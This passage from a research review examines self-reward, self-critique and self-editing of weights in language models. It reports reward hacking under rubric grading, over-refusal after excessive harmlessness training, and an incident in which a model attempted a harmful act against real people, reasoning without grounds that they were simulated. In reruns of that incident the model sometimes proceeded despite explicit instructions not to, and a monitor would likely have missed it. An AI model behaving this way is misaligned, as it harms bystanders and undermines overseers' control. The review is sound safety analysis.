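|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +23.7 points | +2.6 points |
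| True answers | +26.2 points | +9.9 points |

Most of the gain from majority reward was sharpening. A user who already took a majority vote among 64 answers would have gained little from the training. Tan and colleagues' results also suggest this, because every self-reward method in their table made the model less likely to solve a problem at least once in eight tries. The trained models were right more often, but on a narrower range of problems.

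Some of the improvement seems to go beyond sharpening. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest-level problems, and after training it was right on 13 of them. That is about three times as many as would change by chance when drawing new samples. Wilson and colleagues report a much larger effect from Zuo and colleagues' test-time method, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority-vote accuracy on MATH problems from 66.4% to 85.2%.

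Better formatting could explain part of such gains, as it did in Song and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment. A solution whose final answer the script can't read will never match the majority, so training also rewards readable answers. But in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the share of readable answers fell from 84% to 75% between steps 8 and 20, so formatting can't account for improvements in that period, although it could have contributed in the first few steps.

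A useful test is to train the same model with a reward unrelated to correctness. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen models improved even with such a reward. The training experiments described here all used Qwen models, so comparing the trained model with the untrained one probably overstates the benefit of self-reward. Comparing self-reward with training that uses the true answers is fairer, since both would share any gain that doesn't depend on the reward being correct.

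### Models that rewrite their own weights

A model can also take over more of the training process. In SEAL, a method from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its own training data and chooses settings for the update, and ordinary fine-tuning then changes its parameters, or weights. In two papers from November 2026, the model edits its weights directly, without fine-tuning.

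In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B a programming session in which it could read its weights, change them and test the result. It also received its own answers to practice problems, graded against the correct answers. In one session, the model noted that 96% of its completed answers were right but that about 80% of its attempts ran out of tokens. It then searched its weights for something that kept it from finishing.

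Before the model could submit an edit, a program compared the edited and original versions on 256 problems hidden from the model. The model then received the result and decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit. That decision relied on outside labels, as did the model's earlier tests.

In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. On 490 new problems, the three edits raised accuracy from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. The best edit added the same small amount to one setting in 48 layers. With this edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens. On one problem, the original model had repeated a sentence 549 times without answering. The edit seems to have helped the model finish its answers, which is useful but different from improving its reasoning.

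Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy never fell as the sessions went on. But every session started from the original weights, so the later edits didn't build on the earlier ones. Three edits of different quality would arrive in rising order by chance one time in six. The hidden check was also a rough guide, since the best edit and the worst submitted edit both gained 2.5 points on it.

Results from smaller models show how a poor check can miss a harmful edit. In sessions without the hidden problems, a 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, where no edit could lower the score. The 27-billion-parameter model did better under the same rules, withdrawing one edit and submitting another that gained 1.1 points. Both models, however, were using graded answers.

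In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) let a model's edits to itself build on one another. In each of five generations, Qwen3.8-27B proposed up to eight edits, and a program scored them on 500 hidden problems with known answers. The program kept the best edit if it beat the current model, and the edited model then proposed the next ones. Zhang and Li state that acceptance is decided "never by the model's own judgement".

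Accuracy on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. The first four generations each produced an edit that passed, but one of those edits gained only 0.1 points, or two answers out of 2,000, and the fifth generation gained nothing. Since the program kept whichever edit scored best on the hidden problems, some of the increase was probably luck. On 500 problems not used in the selection, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%.

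## Do self-critique loops make a model's behaviour better aligned?

Unlike a mathematics problem, a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi has no answer key against which to check a model's reply. Developers therefore have more reason to rely on the model's own judgement, but they are less likely to notice when it is wrong. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) defines alignment as how reliably a model does what people intended and keeps within the limits they set.

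By that definition, a self-critique loop improves alignment only if the model's behaviour afterwards better matches an independent standard of what people intended. A higher score from the model itself isn't enough. The standard also has to cover requests the model should help with because, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) note in *Constitutional AI*, an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless.

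Suppose people send a model 50 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones, and the model trains on its own verdicts about harm.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Handled as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 78 of 100 |
| After some training | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 85 of 100 |
| After more training | 49 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 74 of 100 |

If the model scores itself only on avoiding harm, its score rises from 60% to 90% and then 98%, but at 98% it handles fewer requests properly than it did at the start.

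### How Constitutional AI works

Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method for making a model less harmful without human labels of harmful responses. Bai and colleagues started with an assistant trained only on human ratings of helpfulness, so it often went along with harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model.

When asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, the assistant recommended an app. It then received a fixed instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its response, and wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. After another instruction to remove the harmful content, it rewrote the response to advise against the hacking and warn of legal trouble.

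The assistant critiqued and revised its response to each prompt four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers had to give it worked examples because it sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original prompts and revised responses, without the critiques, and mixed in ordinary helpful responses so that the model would stay useful.

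In the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A "feedback model" picked the less harmful one by applying a principle, such as choosing the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers used these choices and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train a preference model to score responses. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring responses more likely.

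The feedback model was usually a pretrained model rather than the assistant itself, so strictly speaking its judgments were external feedback. But it came from the same series of models and was not trained on human labels for harm, so it may have missed many of the same problems as the assistant. In one variant, the helpful-only assistant did the judging and reasoned before choosing.

### What the revisions and critiques added

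Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with preference models trained only on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision while helpfulness scores fell, and a combined score rose. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the first revision nearly always removed most of the harm. Later improvements were less obvious, and they warn that preference scores become less reliable as they get higher.

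Those scores may also have risen partly because the revisions became more evasive. The people who supplied the harmlessness comparisons tended to favour evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", and Bai and colleagues think their preference models probably learned to do the same. However, the researchers saw little evasiveness in the revisions they read.

When the researchers had the assistant revise its responses without critiquing them first, small models did worse but large ones did almost as well. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first responses. Similarly, GPT-3.5 blamed the wrong step in the gift-bag problem but still corrected the answer. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but that reason is weaker if many of them are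 wrong.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from the instruction to remove harmful content, which the assistant didn't have when it wrote its first response. The comparison therefore fails the "best-possible" standard of Kamoi and colleagues and can't show that a second pass was necessary.

The best evidence for the method comes from crowdworkers, who held their own conversations with the models and chose between two responses at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The model trained only on revisions was less harmful than the helpful-only assistant, but more harmful than an assistant trained on human labels for harm. After reinforcement learning, it was less harmful than both assistants and lost little helpfulness.

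That result is evidence of better alignment, because people judged the behaviour without relying on the model's own verdicts. But it may overstate the method's benefit, since some of the difference could come from a change in instructions. Crowdworkers were told to prefer a response that explained its objections over an evasive one, while the rival assistant had learned from older comparisons that rewarded evasion.

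Bai and colleagues also tested whether models could judge responses before relying on them to do so. They used 438 pairs of responses in which the researchers had identified the better one. When large models reasoned before choosing, they picked the better response almost as often as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

### Too much of a good thing

With too much training, the model became overly harsh when it answered harmful prompts. It also added stock reassurance to most of these answers, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less useful once someone optimises for it.

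The remedies relied on people reading the responses. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. They also found that when the judge reasoned before giving a verdict, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and training on them produced more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% gave better results. For example, a 99% probability that one response was less harmful was lowered to 60%.

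Bai and colleagues report that the final model was virtually never evasive, but that finding concerns prompts designed to provoke harm. Over-refusal mostly affects innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The helpfulness comparisons would detect some over-refusal, though a direct test would be better. The comparisons are a poor test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because a person choosing the more helpful response may well prefer the flattering one.

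### Are written principles external feedback?

The main argument for calling the principles external feedback is that people chose them, so they contain information about what those people want, which the model's draft may not reflect. The researchers also rewrote some principles after seeing the model's mistakes, so information about those mistakes reached the model.

However, a principle against illegal advice doesn't specify which advice is illegal, so the model has to judge each case. The principle can't correct a wrong judgement, which then becomes training data. The principles are also short and general. If a model has to choose as a wise and ethical person would, it can use only what it has already learned about such people.

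The feedback on any single response is only as external as the judge that applies the principle, so it is intrinsic when the model judges itself. But across the whole project, people supplied the principles, the worked examples and the helpfulness labels, and decided when training had gone too far. A reader can spot a badly written principle by reading it, but to find out whether the model misapplies a good one, someone has to check its judgments on actual cases.

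### Asking a model to be fair

If most of the improvement comes from the instruction, giving the model that instruction from the start should also help. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. In one of their questions, a grandson and grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the model has to say which of them wasn't comfortable using the phone. The right answer is that it can't be determined from the description. A model that relies on stereotypes will choose the grandfather.

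Without further instructions, larger models showed more bias. A one-sentence request for an unbiased answer reduced the bias score of the largest model (175 billion parameters) by about 43%. When the model also wrote out how it could avoid stereotypes before answering, the reduction was about 84%. Ganguli and colleagues call this moral self-correction, although the model never reviews a draft. The results show that the model had the relevant knowledge and could apply it on a first attempt.

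A model given such an instruction can also overcorrect. In another experiment, models advised a law professor on whether to admit students to a class, and the researchers changed only the student's race. With no instruction about fairness, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. When it had the instruction and reasoned first, it was 7 points more likely to do so. The result also varied with the amount of training from human feedback. With the instruction but no reasoning, the model was 15 points less likely to recommend Black students early in that training, about equally likely later, and eventually 10 points more likely.

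Ganguli and colleagues take no position on which outcome is right, since some people would defend a preference that makes up for past injustice. But the instruction told the model not to base its recommendation on race at all, and by that standard it over-corrected. Reviewing its recommendations one at a time probably wouldn't have revealed this, because a recommendation to admit a particular student can look reasonable. The imbalance shows up only across many pairs of students who differ in nothing but race.

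The researchers could also steer the model's choice of pronouns for nurses, surgeons and other workers in opposite directions. With one instruction, the pronouns had no correlation with the share of women in each job, and with another they matched that share almost exactly. This looks more like following instructions than moving towards the model's own moral standard. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that someone could reverse the technique to produce unethical responses.

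They found that moral self-correction appeared at about 22 billion parameters. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) questions the ability itself. It tested models' moral sensitivity and examined their internal states, and concluded that models are not morally sensitive and can't use external feedback effectively while correcting themselves. These results can be compatible, because a model can produce less biased answers on request without being good at recognising bias.

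### Is a stable answer a better one?

*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the instruction is repeated. It tested six tasks, including removing toxic language, avoiding social bias and answering questions about images, for five or ten rounds each. Performance improved and then levelled off within about six rounds on average, and usually after the first round on multiple-choice questions.

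Liu and colleagues treat this stability as a strength, and knowing that further rounds won't undo the gains is useful. But a process can also settle on a bad answer. By the arithmetic of repeated revision, a model that starts above its break-even accuracy settles at a lower accuracy than it started with.

Their own experiments show this too. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxicity and compared the direction it had learned with the internal states of a 7-billion-parameter model. With moral instructions, those states moved away from toxicity and settled. With immoral instructions, the states settled at a more toxic point than with no instruction. In another test, the researchers gave moral instructions in most rounds and immoral ones in rounds 2, 5 and 8. Each immoral instruction immediately made the internal state more toxic, whatever had come before.

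The stable state therefore depended on the instruction, and earlier rounds with moral instructions gave little protection against a later immoral one. Liu and colleagues also found that the model's uncertainty kept falling after its performance had levelled off, so anyone who treated rising confidence as progress would have continued the loop after it stopped helping.

### Grading against a rubric

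More recent training methods often break a general principle into a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge can check separately. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained partly by grading its own responses this way. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), Moonshot first taught K2 to judge using existing preference data, some of it from humans. K2 then answered a wide range of prompts, and another instance of K2 used the rubrics to compare the responses in pairs.

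centron's *Kimi K2 Post-Training*, a vendor's tutorial, describes rubrics that ask for clarity and conversational fluency and forbid opening a response with praise. The ban on praise targets a visible sign of sycophancy. A model could obey it and still agree with a user who is wrong, so a proper test would have to look at whether the model changes a correct answer to please someone.

The tutorial also reports that Moonshot kept refining the judge during training, using results from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. This should make the judge harder to fool than one that learns only from its own verdicts, which can end up rewarding agreement. However, a judge that is good at recognising wrong sums may still miss manipulative or careless advice.

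In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far rubric scores can differ from the quality of the answers. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models from different companies then checked the grades, but its judgements were not used in training.

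The weak grader's score rose sharply during training, while the panel's score soon levelled off. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the criteria newly credited to the model were rejected by all three panel members. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when a response met only half of a criterion, or crediting a claim that the response only implied.

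Even with the strong grader, judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges who compared the responses without rubrics preferred the untrained one. The rubrics mostly rewarded responses for what they included, and the trained model's responses became more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The judges were models, so their preferences don't directly measure what people want, although they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders typically agree with one another.

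Unlike K2, which graded itself, the model in this experiment was trained with separate graders. Self-grading could plausibly make the problem worse, since models tend to accept their own mistakes more readily than other models', but this experiment didn't test that.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a useful warning sign in the model's own probabilities. They had the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how probable those responses were with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking at roughly the point where the panel's score peaked, while the grader's own score continued to rise. So a model's probabilities can help show when training has stopped working. They are unlikely to reveal a fault in the rubric, because the method treats the model's rubric-guided responses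 as the target.

### Judging an act and doing it

Constitutional AI can improve a model's behaviour only if the model judges better than it behaves. An incident at AISI gave unusually direct evidence of such a difference. During a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a harmful act against real people who had nothing to do with the test, after reasoning that those people were simulated.

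*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. With about four pieces, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the act would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but when left to continue its task, it went ahead in every run even with all 16.

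In simulated security exercises, six of the seven models frequently did what they had called harmful when asked separately. This gap between judgement and behaviour varied with the question, and was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the person was real. The same models may behave differently in other work.

The models could make the right judgement but often didn't make it while they were working. Among the runs in which a model went ahead, only 11% to 57% contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model. Asking the model a separate question before a risky act might therefore prevent some harm, provided that the answer can block the act. A reminder the model can ignore is less dependable. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to proceed, Mythos 5 still proceeded in 3 of 25 runs.

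A separate question doesn't help if the model also gets the answer wrong, as Mythos 5 often did when it had less evidence. Many of its reasons for thinking that the person was simulated didn't support that conclusion. Across all the models, every clearly invalid reason that the researchers found favoured a conclusion that allowed the task to continue. Ordinary carelessness should have produced some mistakes in the other direction. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, though they acknowledge that their evidence about its cause is indirect. In its own investigation of security incidents, Anthropic similarly found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

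Suppose a model is about to carry out 100 harmful acts and would label 60 of them harmful if asked. A check that asks before every act and blocks those labelled harmful would stop those 60. The model would label the other 40 acceptable, so they would go ahead, and training it on its own labels would reinforce that error.

An outside check can fail in the same way if it relies on the model's explanation without verifying it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

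Later models did better in a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final harmful step in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, a suspicion Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations the models don't recognise as tests.
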